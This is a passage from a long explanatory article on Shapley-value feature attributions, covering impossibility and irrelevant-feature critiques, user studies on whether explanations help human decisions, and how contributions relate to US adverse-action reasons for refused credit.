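|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | +2 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In model A, x contributes +2, but raising x to 2 lowers the prediction from 3 to 0. In model B, x has a contribution of 0, even though every change in x changes the prediction. These contributions are exact, so a better estimator would not change them. A conditional value function would not change them either, because x is the only feature and there is no other to condition on.

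Researchers read contributions this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of inference can be no better than guessing. Their theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

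- A method is complete if it has the efficiency property, so its contributions always sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), each feature gets the contribution it would get in its own function alone.

For such additive models, the two properties leave only one possible answer:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

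Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. LIME is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem treats the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user sees the contributions for one instance and wants to know how the model responds when feature j moves by at most δ and the other features stay put. There are two candidate answers, for example that the prediction rises with the feature or that it falls. The user's rule may be anything that turns contributions into a choice, including one that involves a coin flip. Two numbers measure how good the rule is:

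- Specificity is the probability that the user answers "rises" when the prediction does rise.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the user answers "falls" when the prediction does fall.

Both are worst-case figures, taken over all the models that the user considers possible. Someone who ignores the contributions and answers "falls" 30% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which sum to 1. According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat that sum:

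specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the instance, and at least one example in the reference data must lie outside the range of changes that the user cares about. Second, the class of models must include ones that combine any candidate behaviour near the instance with straight-line pieces further away. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this second condition.

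The proof works because a contribution depends on the model's average prediction, which depends on its predictions far from the instance. Suppose a feature z is uniform between −1 and 1, the instance has z = 0, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.2. One model predicts z and another predicts −z, except that when |z| > 0.2, both also subtract 3.125 × (|z| − 0.2). Each model then has an average prediction of −1 and a prediction of 0 at the instance. Both therefore give the feature a contribution of +1, although increasing z slightly from 0 raises one prediction and lowers the other. Adding the extra term instead of subtracting it gives a contribution of −1, and changing the 3.125 can give any other contribution.

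A rule that uses only the contributions must output "falls" with the same probability p for both of these models, so its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p. Adding other features doesn't help, because their contributions are 0 in both cases if neither model uses them.

Some earlier results were narrower than the new theorem, which applies at any instance. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, for example, proved that continuous attribution methods can fail to guide people who want a different decision, but their proof covers only instances near the boundary where the decision switches.

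### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply if the user knows that the model is linear. The contribution is then βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), so dividing it by the difference between the feature's value and its average gives the slope. This fails only when the feature equals its average, as in model B. The user still needs to know the average, because a positive contribution from a below-average value means the slope is negative.

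The model's gradient, which is its slope in each feature at the instance, reliably shows whether the prediction is sensitive to very small changes in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail to show this, however small the changes are.

Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of models on average, because a worst-case result might matter little if the bad cases were rare. One model in the family is a·x² − x at x = 1, where a comes from a standard normal distribution. If the reference values average 0 and their squares average 3/4, the slope is 2a − 1 and the contribution is a/4 − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 1/2 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for the family between 25% and 50%, but that range depends on the reference data. If the values average 0.8 and their squares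 average 0.7, the signs differ only about 6% of the time.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can have three desirable properties at once, two of which are being faithful to the model and staying stable across models. In the copied-feature example, the models f = x1 and f = x2 make the same predictions on all real cases, but a faithful ranking puts x1 first for one and x2 first for the other, so it is not stable across models. The paper wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when Shapley values have both.

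### Experiments on eight data sets

Models trained on real data might behave more simply than the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three of images, and explained 20 test instances for each network. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, using 20 altered copies of the instance, and measured how the network's output changed.

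The contributions had to predict the answers to two questions:

| Question | Rule for answering yes |
|---|---|
| Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? | The contribution is above a threshold |
| Does the output vary unusually strongly, more than in 80% of comparable cases? | The size of the contribution, ignoring its sign, is above a threshold |

Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds for each rule and plotted the rate of correct "yes" answers against the rate of false ones. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better than guessing on some tabular tasks. On images, where the features were single pixels, every method was close to guessing.

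The first rule may account for part of SHAP's poor result. Even in a linear model, the sign of a contribution matches the sign of the slope only when the feature is above its average. For a feature spread evenly around its average, the rule would be right about half the time. A user who also knew the average could work out the slope exactly. So the experiment is good evidence against reading the sign as the direction of a feature's effect, which people do, but weaker evidence that the contributions contain no useful information. The second rule ignores the sign, so this problem does not explain why SHAP also did badly on the second question.

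As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters near an instance, the analyst tries random values in the relevant range and checks whether the output changes. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, a change of size ε can't hide in a very narrow interval. With n queries, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

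1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For a rate of 1, a range of 0.05 and an output change of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the effect, so five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises steeply when the effect may depend on several features at once. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, the chance per query falls to about 0.4¹⁰, or 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 queries would give a sensitivity of over 90%. They consider finding more efficient tests with similar guarantees an open problem.

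### Features that are irrelevant to a prediction

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, raise a separate objection based on logic. They start from sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set is sufficient if fixing its features at the instance's values keeps the prediction the same whatever values the other features take, like an anchor with no exceptions. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature is also never a necessary part of a change that would alter the prediction.

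An irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, even in a model as simple as "x1 or x2". When x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, the only minimal sufficient set is x1 alone, so x2 is irrelevant, but its Shapley value is −1/8.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example of a larger mismatch, using four binary features. The model predicts 1 if x4 is 1 and exactly two of x1, x2 and x3 are 1. In the instance, all four features are 1, so the prediction is 0. Fixing x1, x2 and x3 at 1 guarantees this prediction, and any set of features that guarantees it must include all three, so x4 is irrelevant. The table shows how the expected prediction changes when x4 becomes known, assuming that all combinations are equally likely.

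| How many of x1, x2, x3 are known | x4 unknown | x4 known | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | +3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | +1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has a total weight of 1/4, so x4 gets a contribution of 11/64, or about +0.17. The relevant features get about −0.12 each, so x4 ranks first by absolute size even though it is irrelevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features that is four or more. In this example, the gap grows with the number of features. If ten features replace x1, x2 and x3, and the model predicts 1 when exactly nine of those ten are 1 and the last feature is also 1, the irrelevant feature gets about +0.090 and each of the others about −0.0095.

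In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) counted how many of the 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features have at least one instance with each problem.

| Problem | Share of functions |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero contribution | 99.67% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a contribution of 0 | 11.90% |
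| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero contribution and a relevant one has 0 | 3.96% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% |

Each function has 16 instances, so the problems are rarer when counted by instance. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10% of instances and ranks first in about 0.16%. Most of these functions are very unlike trained models. However, Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six benchmark data sets with six to ten binary features, and found that an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of instances, depending on the data set. The rate was over half for three of the six.

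The problem also arises when predictions are not yes-or-no. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give an example with two binary features and a number α that the model's builder can choose.

| x1, x2 | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0, 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

For the instance (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the prediction and x2 is irrelevant, yet the contributions are 0 for x1 and α for x2. As in the proof by Bilodeau and colleagues, predictions for other inputs can give a contribution any value without affecting how the model responds to changing x2 in this instance. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the objection to models whose output can change only at a limited rate, so the problem does not depend on sudden jumps in the output.

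The NeurIPS conference, which had published Lundberg and Lee's paper on SHAP, rejected *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*. *Communications of the ACM* accepted a revised version of *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

### The reply that contributions are comparisons

One reply to both objections is that contributions compare the instance with the reference data and were never meant to measure sensitivity or identify what guarantees a prediction. In the four-feature example, the average prediction is 3/8 among inputs with x4 = 1 and 0 among inputs with x4 = 0. Having x4 = 1 therefore favours a prediction of 1, and the contribution of +0.17 reflects this, although the other three values outweigh it.

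Huang and Marques-Silva object that researchers promised more, quoting Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. But that statement rests on the dummy property, which covers only features that make no difference to any coalition. The feature x4 makes a difference to most coalitions, so the property doesn't require its Shapley value to be 0. "No influence on the prediction" describes the property loosely and is easy to read as a claim about the single instance.

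Marques-Silva and Huang also anticipate the defence that x4's positive sign sets it apart from the three features that led to the prediction of 0. They answer that x4 plays no part in keeping the prediction at 0 or changing it. This is a good argument against ranking features by the size of their contributions and presenting the top ones as the reasons for a decision. In the example, that ranking would put x4 first, although the prediction is 0 because x1, x2 and x3 are all 1. The argument doesn't show that the comparison itself is wrong, so Marques-Silva and Huang go too far when they conclude that every tool based on these values is fundamentally flawed.

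In *Shapley Values*, Molnar now cites Bilodeau and colleagues to warn readers about the first misreading. A positive Shapley value, Molnar writes, doesn't mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. For model A, a ceteris paribus plot beside the contribution would show that the prediction peaks at x = 1.

### Changing the value function

Marques-Silva and colleagues used to blame the Shapley value itself for the mismatch, but now they blame the value function. They keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected prediction with a logical test that gives a coalition a value of 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call the results "corrected SHAP scores" in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

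| Model and instance | Usual contributions | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| "x1 or x2" at (1, 1) | 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| "x1 or x2" at (1, 0) | 3/8, −1/8 | 1, 0 |
| Four-feature example | −0.12, −0.12, −0.12, +0.17 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Two-feature example with α | 0, α | 1, 0 |

Irrelevant features now always get 0 and relevant ones always get a positive score. But the scores sum to 1 rather than to the prediction minus the average, so they are not in euros or percentage points. They are also never negative, because learning the values of more features can't make a sufficient set insufficient. They therefore don't show which features counted for the prediction and which against it.

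For numerical predictions, the analyst also has to decide how large a change in the output must be to count. Suppose the model is 100·x1 + x2, both features range from 0 to 1, and the instance is (1, 1). If any change counts, only the two features together guarantee the prediction, so each gets half the credit, even though x1 has 100 times the effect of x2. If changes of up to 1 don't count, x1 alone guarantees the prediction and gets all the credit. With uniform reference data, the usual contributions are 50 for x1 and 0.5 for x2.

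The repair is also hard to compute. A score that is 0 only for irrelevant features would show which features are relevant, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that determining this is NP-hard for some very simple kinds of classifier, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper proposes other measures derived from the Shapley value that avoid the same flaws, but they have the same difficulty. Marques-Silva and colleagues estimate their scores instead of computing them exactly.

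### Using counterfactuals as reference data

A less drastic change is to keep the usual value function but replace the reference data with counterfactuals for the instance. The contributions then compare the instance with cases that received the other decision. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, prove under what conditions this gives the same result as simply counting how often the counterfactuals change each feature.

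To make the two measures comparable, they apply the Shapley value to the model's yes-or-no decision instead of its score, and in the counting measure they divide one unit of credit for each counterfactual equally among the features it changes. The two measures then agree if every counterfactual is maximally sparse, meaning that undoing any of its changes, alone or with others, restores the original decision. If the changes in such a counterfactual are undone one at a time, the first one undone restores the decision, so its feature gets all the credit. Across all possible orders, each of the c changed features comes first equally often, so each gets 1/c, as in the counting measure.

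Without sparsity, the results can differ widely. In an example from the paper, the decision is positive if x1 is 1 and either x2 is 1 or both x3 and x4 are 1. A fifth feature has no effect. All five features are 1 in the instance and 0 in the counterfactual.

| Feature | Shapley value | Share of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 7/12 | 1/5 |
| x2 | 3/12 | 1/5 |
| x3 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| x4 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
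| x5 | 0 | 1/5 |

Counting changes gives x5, which the model does not use, as much credit as x1. The model has three sparse counterfactuals, which change x1 alone, x2 and x3, or x2 and x4. With these three as the reference data, both measures give 1/3 each to x1 and x2, 1/6 each to x3 and x4, and 0 to x5.

Sparsity also changes the explanations of real models considerably. Albini and colleagues compared how explanations of boosted trees ranked the features with and without sparse counterfactuals, using two credit datasets and one census dataset. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.84 for the Shapley versions and from 0.03 to 0.77 for the counting versions. Sparse counterfactuals can also be less plausible as real cases.

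*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides the change in prediction between an instance and a single counterfactual among the features. Earlier Shapley methods for this task split every interaction equally among the features involved, but in *Aumann-SHAP* the split depends on how the model behaves between the two points.

Even when the reference is a counterfactual, a contribution doesn't measure the effect of changing one feature. For the model "x1 or x2" at (1, 1), each feature contributes 1/2 relative to (0, 0), but changing x1 alone to 0 leaves the prediction at 1.

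## Experiments on whether contributions help people

An exact contribution can still be useless to the person who reads it. Researchers have tested explanations on students, fraud analysts, doctors and members of the public, and they have measured at least four different outcomes:

- Understanding: can people predict what the model will do?
- Joint accuracy: do people who see a prediction with its explanation make better decisions?
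- Reliance on wrong predictions: how often do people follow the model when it is wrong? *Engaging with AI* (2025) calls this over-reliance, and calls insufficient use of correct suggestions under-reliance.
- Stated trust: what do people say about the model and its explanations?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures used in such experiments, lists trust separately from accuracy and over-reliance. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and leave another unchanged or make it worse.

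### Crickets and insecticide

In a 2014 paper, Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested whether contributions help people who are not machine learning experts. Each of 122 computer science students worked through two sets of cases with pencil and paper, with eight minutes per set. Each set had seven solved cases, which showed three features and the model's prediction, and four unsolved cases, for which the student had to work out the prediction. In the second set, the solved cases also showed each feature's contribution, calculated over all subsets of features.

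One set was about how often crickets chirp. Its features were the cricket's length, the humidity and the temperature. The students were not told that only the temperature mattered.

| Length | Humidity | Temperature | Chirps per minute | Contribution of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.76 | 70 | 12 | 52 | −60 |
| 11.56 | 55 | 16 | 82 | −30 |
| 11.86 | 32 | 22 | 127 | +15 |
| 12.12 | 80 | 12 | 60 | −52 |
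| 12.31 | 74 | 28 | 172 | +60 |
| 11.65 | 44 | 21 | 120 | +8 |
| 11.34 | 72 | 25 | 150 | +38 |

Length and humidity had contributions of 0 in every case. Each temperature contribution is simply the number of chirps minus 112, so the only real news was the zeros, which told students to ignore two of the three columns. After that the rule is easy to find. Between 16 and 28 degrees the chirps rise from 82 to 172, or 7.5 per degree. For an unsolved case at 27 degrees, this gives 164.5, and the correct answer was 165. (The fourth row does not quite fit, since the rule gives 52 chirps at 12 degrees.)

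In the other set, the model predicted the percentage of insects killed from the type of insecticide, the amount and the temperature. Here the temperature was irrelevant, and the contributions contained more information. For 250 ml of insecticide A, the prediction was 2%, with contributions of −25 for the type and −20 for the amount. For 250 ml of insecticide C, it was 56%, with +31 for the type and −22 for the amount. A student could see from this that C is stronger than A and that 250 ml is a small dose. One unsolved case involved insecticide D, which appeared in none of the solved cases, so the students had to guess.

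The experiment had two variants. In one, 56 first-year students did the same set twice, first without contributions and then with them. In the other, 66 students (52 first-year students and 14 fourth-year students who had experience with data mining) did one set without contributions and then the other set with them.

For each unsolved case, Štrumbelj and Kononenko ranked the students' errors from smallest to largest, and the table gives the average ranks. The last column, calculated from the ranks, is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen prediction made with contributions was better than a randomly chosen one made without them, so 50% would mean no difference.

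| Students | Set | Rank without | Rank with | p value | Chance of being better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same set twice | crickets | 36.00 | 20.00 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 79% |
| Same set twice | insecticide | 29.50 | 26.50 | 0.00023 | 55% |
| Different sets, first-year | crickets | 30.75 | 21.25 | 0.0000064 | 68% |
| Different sets, first-year | insecticide | 28.25 | 23.75 | 0.015 | 59% |
| Different sets, fourth-year | crickets | 7.75 | 6.62 | 0.049 | 58% |
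| Different sets, fourth-year | insecticide | 8.30 | 5.70 | 0.012 | 69% |

The paper labels the top two rows as the second variant. This appears to be a mistake, because those rows cover two groups of 28 students, which add up to the 56 in the first variant, and the other four rows already cover all 66 students in the second.

Predictions were better with contributions in every row, but the p values probably overstate the evidence. With 28 pairs of results, the test cannot give a p value below about 7 × 10⁻⁹, even if every student improves. Štrumbelj and Kononenko presumably counted each student's four predictions as separate observations, although a student who has found the rule will get all four nearly right. The results with p values between 0.01 and 0.05 might not be significant after correcting for this.

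The contributions also always came second. In the first variant, students had already spent eight minutes on the same cases, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. The second variant removes that problem, but those students had still practised on one set before they saw any contributions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko thought such an effect unlikely because the tasks were simple and short. Giving half of the students the contributions first would have shown whether they were right.

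The experiment is reasonable evidence that contributions help people learn a simple rule. Each rule had at most two relevant features, and in the cricket task contributions helped mostly by pointing to the right column, so the results do not show that contributions would help with a model that has fifty interacting features. The students also made no decisions of their own and had no reason to suspect that the model was wrong, so the experiment did not test joint accuracy or whether people trust a model when they should.

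### Decisions with a prediction on the screen

People who use a model at work can usually see its prediction and need to decide whether to act on it, so a fair test of an explanation compares people who see the prediction and the explanation with people who see only the prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) made this comparison and included a third group that got no help. The predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but the explanations added no specific benefit. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effects of the prediction and the explanation within a single decision by revealing them in stages.

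*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the largest meta-analysis of such comparisons. It combines 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured the share of correct decisions in tasks with a right answer. It excludes studies that, like the 2014 experiment, asked people to predict a model's output. The effects in the table are in standard deviations.

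| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction only | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – feature contributions and importances | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals and anchors | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |
| – studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
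| – studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit comes from the prediction. If people's accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one extra correct decision in a hundred. Contributions did slightly better than the other kinds of explanation, but the differences between the kinds were not statistically significant. The contributions category also includes heatmaps and global importance scores, which are not covered here.

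The last two rows are a reason to doubt even the small effect. Haag rated each study for problems such as unclear random assignment or participants excluded after the fact. Studies with more problems reported larger gains from explanations. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

### Reviewing fraud and credit cases

An average over many tasks may hide a benefit for people who review cases for a living. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested Shapley values in a setting close to theirs. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. Their 37 participants reviewed cases from five data sets, covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy. Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, and about two-thirds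 of the 37 had used Shapley explanations before.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and could look up the feature values. Most cases also included a bar chart of the four largest contributions, with short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high", while the rest had no explanation. The contributions came from one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed in how they filled in absent features. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. This produced 3,735 reviews.

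The table shows some of the results as odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value of 1 means no difference from giving no explanation. For clarity, it means an average rating.

| Version | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, whole rows | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, separate draws | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactuals as reference data | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
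| Average values as reference point | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Zeros as reference point | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

No version reliably changed accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. For someone who is right 80% of the time without explanations, the odds ratio of 1.19 would mean being right 83% of the time, with a margin of error from about 77% to 87%.

Confidence rose clearly with three of the versions: conditional values, counterfactuals and average values. With the marginal version that draws whole rows, which is close to what the shap package computes by default, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that explanations "consistently" raised confidence. They see the higher confidence as a risk of automation bias, in which people defer to a machine without enough scrutiny. But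 it is only indirect evidence of over-reliance, because people can feel surer of decisions they would have made anyway.

Participants' odds of a correct decision fell as the model's score got further from the truth. The size of the model's error mattered far more than which explanation participants saw. Some of the cases with large model errors may also have been hard for people, but the contributions did not help participants avoid mistakes on them.

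The study also compared people's ratings with scores that researchers often use to judge explanations without human participants. One score measures how quickly the model becomes uncertain as the most important features are removed. None of these scores was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence. People reported lower confidence when explanations concentrated the credit on a few features, even though such explanations are supposed to be easier to read.

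### Following the model when it is wrong

Explanations can change which mistakes people make without changing their overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people follow it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 40% of those where it is wrong. With explanations, they follow it in 95% and 60%. They make 16 mistakes either way, but the number that come from following the model when it is wrong rises from 8 to 12.

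| | Correct where the model is right | Correct where the model is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| Prediction and explanation | 76 | 8 | 84 |

The total is the same, but people now accept 12 of the model's 20 errors instead of 8. That matters if the errors have serious consequences, or if an organisation employs reviewers to catch them.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed the AI more often when they saw an explanation written by a language model, and much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Their accuracy hardly changed. They were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw the prediction alone.

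The effect may depend on what the reader already knows. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which members of the public and primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, it lowered the public's accuracy by 14.6% on its own and by 21.1% with a written explanation. When the diagnosis was right, the explanation raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone did. Doctors were harder to mislead, and written explanations did not make them significantly more or less accurate than the diagnosis alone. However, with the explanations, the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better.

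Both studies used fluent text, which may persuade people more than a bar chart does, so they show that explanations can increase over-reliance but not how much feature contributions increase it. In *Engaging with AI*, neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people matched their reliance to the AI's correctness.

Explanations also fail to help if people don't look at them when they need them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) recorded where physicians looked in a simulated clinical setting while an AI system recommended treatments, some of them unsafe. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they paid no extra attention to the explanations beside the unsafe ones, whichever of the four types was shown. Physicians' reports of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how much they had looked at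 it.

### What clinicians say about SHAP charts

That mismatch is a problem for much of the medical research on SHAP, which relies on what clinicians say. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports that used SHAP values and text from a language model to explain how a system had classified heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. None of them saw the predictions without explanations for comparison, and the survey did not test whether the cardiologists would notice a wrong classification.

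People can also like a chart they do not fully understand. Clinicians interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* strongly supported SHAP charts and praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. But several found the axis labels and units unclear at first, and one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A short explanation cleared this up. *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life*, which covers a tool for patients with the nerve disease ALS, also concluded that clinicians needed a spoken explanation to understand SHAP values well enough.

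Many of the clinicians interviewed also approved of the charts because the charts matched their own experience. One was pleased that the chart ranked a blood marker of heart strain first, as they would have guessed. Such agreement is some evidence that the model has learned sensible medicine, but it does not show that the prediction for a particular patient is right. A model can weigh the expected features in the expected direction and still be wrong about an unusual patient.

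Explanations do not always raise trust. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, healthcare professionals rated a model's output with and without an explanation. The explanation made no significant difference to their trust, their satisfaction or their sense of understanding how the model had reached its recommendation. Most already had a positive view of the output alone, and those with less expertise found it more helpful. In a 2022 preprint of the same study, Lee, Freitas and their co-authors reported that a significant group of participants showed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

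Small samples add to the uncertainty. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need to be in hospital. The study had ten clinicians, and only two took part in sessions where they talked through their reasoning.

### Why the results differ

The students in the 2014 study had to work out what the model does, which is what contributions describe. The fraud reviewers instead had to judge whether the model was right about a case. Contributions do not show this, because the bar chart for a false alarm looks as tidy as the one for a real fraud.

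A reader can still catch an error if the explanation conflicts with something they know. In the husky-and-wolf test, the students knew that snow is not part of a wolf. But a reviewer who sees that the time of a payment added 0.1 to its risk score usually has no such knowledge to check it against.

Some of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Suppose a person alone is right 70% of the time, an AI system alone 85%, the two together 80%, and the two with an explanation 81%. Haag's comparison would show a small gain from the explanation. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, would count the same result as a loss, because they compare the pair with whichever partner does better alone. By that standard, the person should leave the decision to the AI.

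Berger and colleagues re-analysed 74 studies to find out whether people do better when they are told the right answer after each case. The effects are again in standard deviations.

| Studies with explanations | Effect against the better partner alone | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 | 148 |
| Feedback after each case | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 | 24 |

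Feedback could make up for missing knowledge, because it lets people learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany errors. The students in the 2014 study had something similar, since they could check any idea about the rule against seven known answers. Most experiments on decisions give no such feedback. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), for example, participants judged 15 cases about the academic careers of Portuguese students. They received advice that was right in 11 of the cases, and in the second round they also saw SHAP explanations. The researchers did not tell them which of their answers were correct, to avoid influencing their trust in the AI.

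The evidence that feedback helps is limited. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback, and the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the better results may come from something else those ten studies have in common.

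## Giving reasons for a refused loan or contract

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give its principal reasons or offer to give them on request. The reasons don't have to help the applicant next time. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act give people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with automated systems. Feature contributions come close to what US law requires, but they fit the European rules less well.

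### What a US lender has to state

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender with a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

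The notice can be very short. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A lender that uses contributions therefore needs their signs and sizes only to choose which factors to name, and the applicant may never see those values.

Some reasons for a refusal don't come from the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, it must give the bankruptcy as a reason, which a list of contributions to the credit score might not include. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

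### Two reference groups, two top reasons

A traditional scoring system gives an applicant points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a minimum. The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and names the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average of all applicants, and the other uses the average of those whose total was at or slightly above the minimum.

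Suppose the minimum is 140 points and an applicant has 100.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 75 | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Level of debt | 28 | 50 | 48 | 22 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 32 | 45 | 44 | 13 | 12 |
| Total | 100 | 170 | 142 | 70 | 42 |

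This applicant's main problem is payment history when compared with all applicants, but debt when compared with those who just passed. Payment history comes last in the second comparison because the people who just passed have mediocre payment records themselves. Either method satisfies the commentary. A lender with three factors could list them all, but with twenty, the choice of comparison group can determine which four the applicant reads about.

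A scorecard is an additive model, so these shortfalls are feature contributions with the sign reversed. With all applicants as reference data, the contributions are −35, −22 and −13, which sum to −70, this applicant's total minus the average total. The commentary's two methods therefore both rank factors by their Shapley values, but use different reference data.

Improving the score for either top reason alone would not change the outcome. Raising the payment history score to the average of all applicants would bring the total to 135, and raising the debt score to the average of those who just passed would bring it to 120.

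### From scorecards to black boxes

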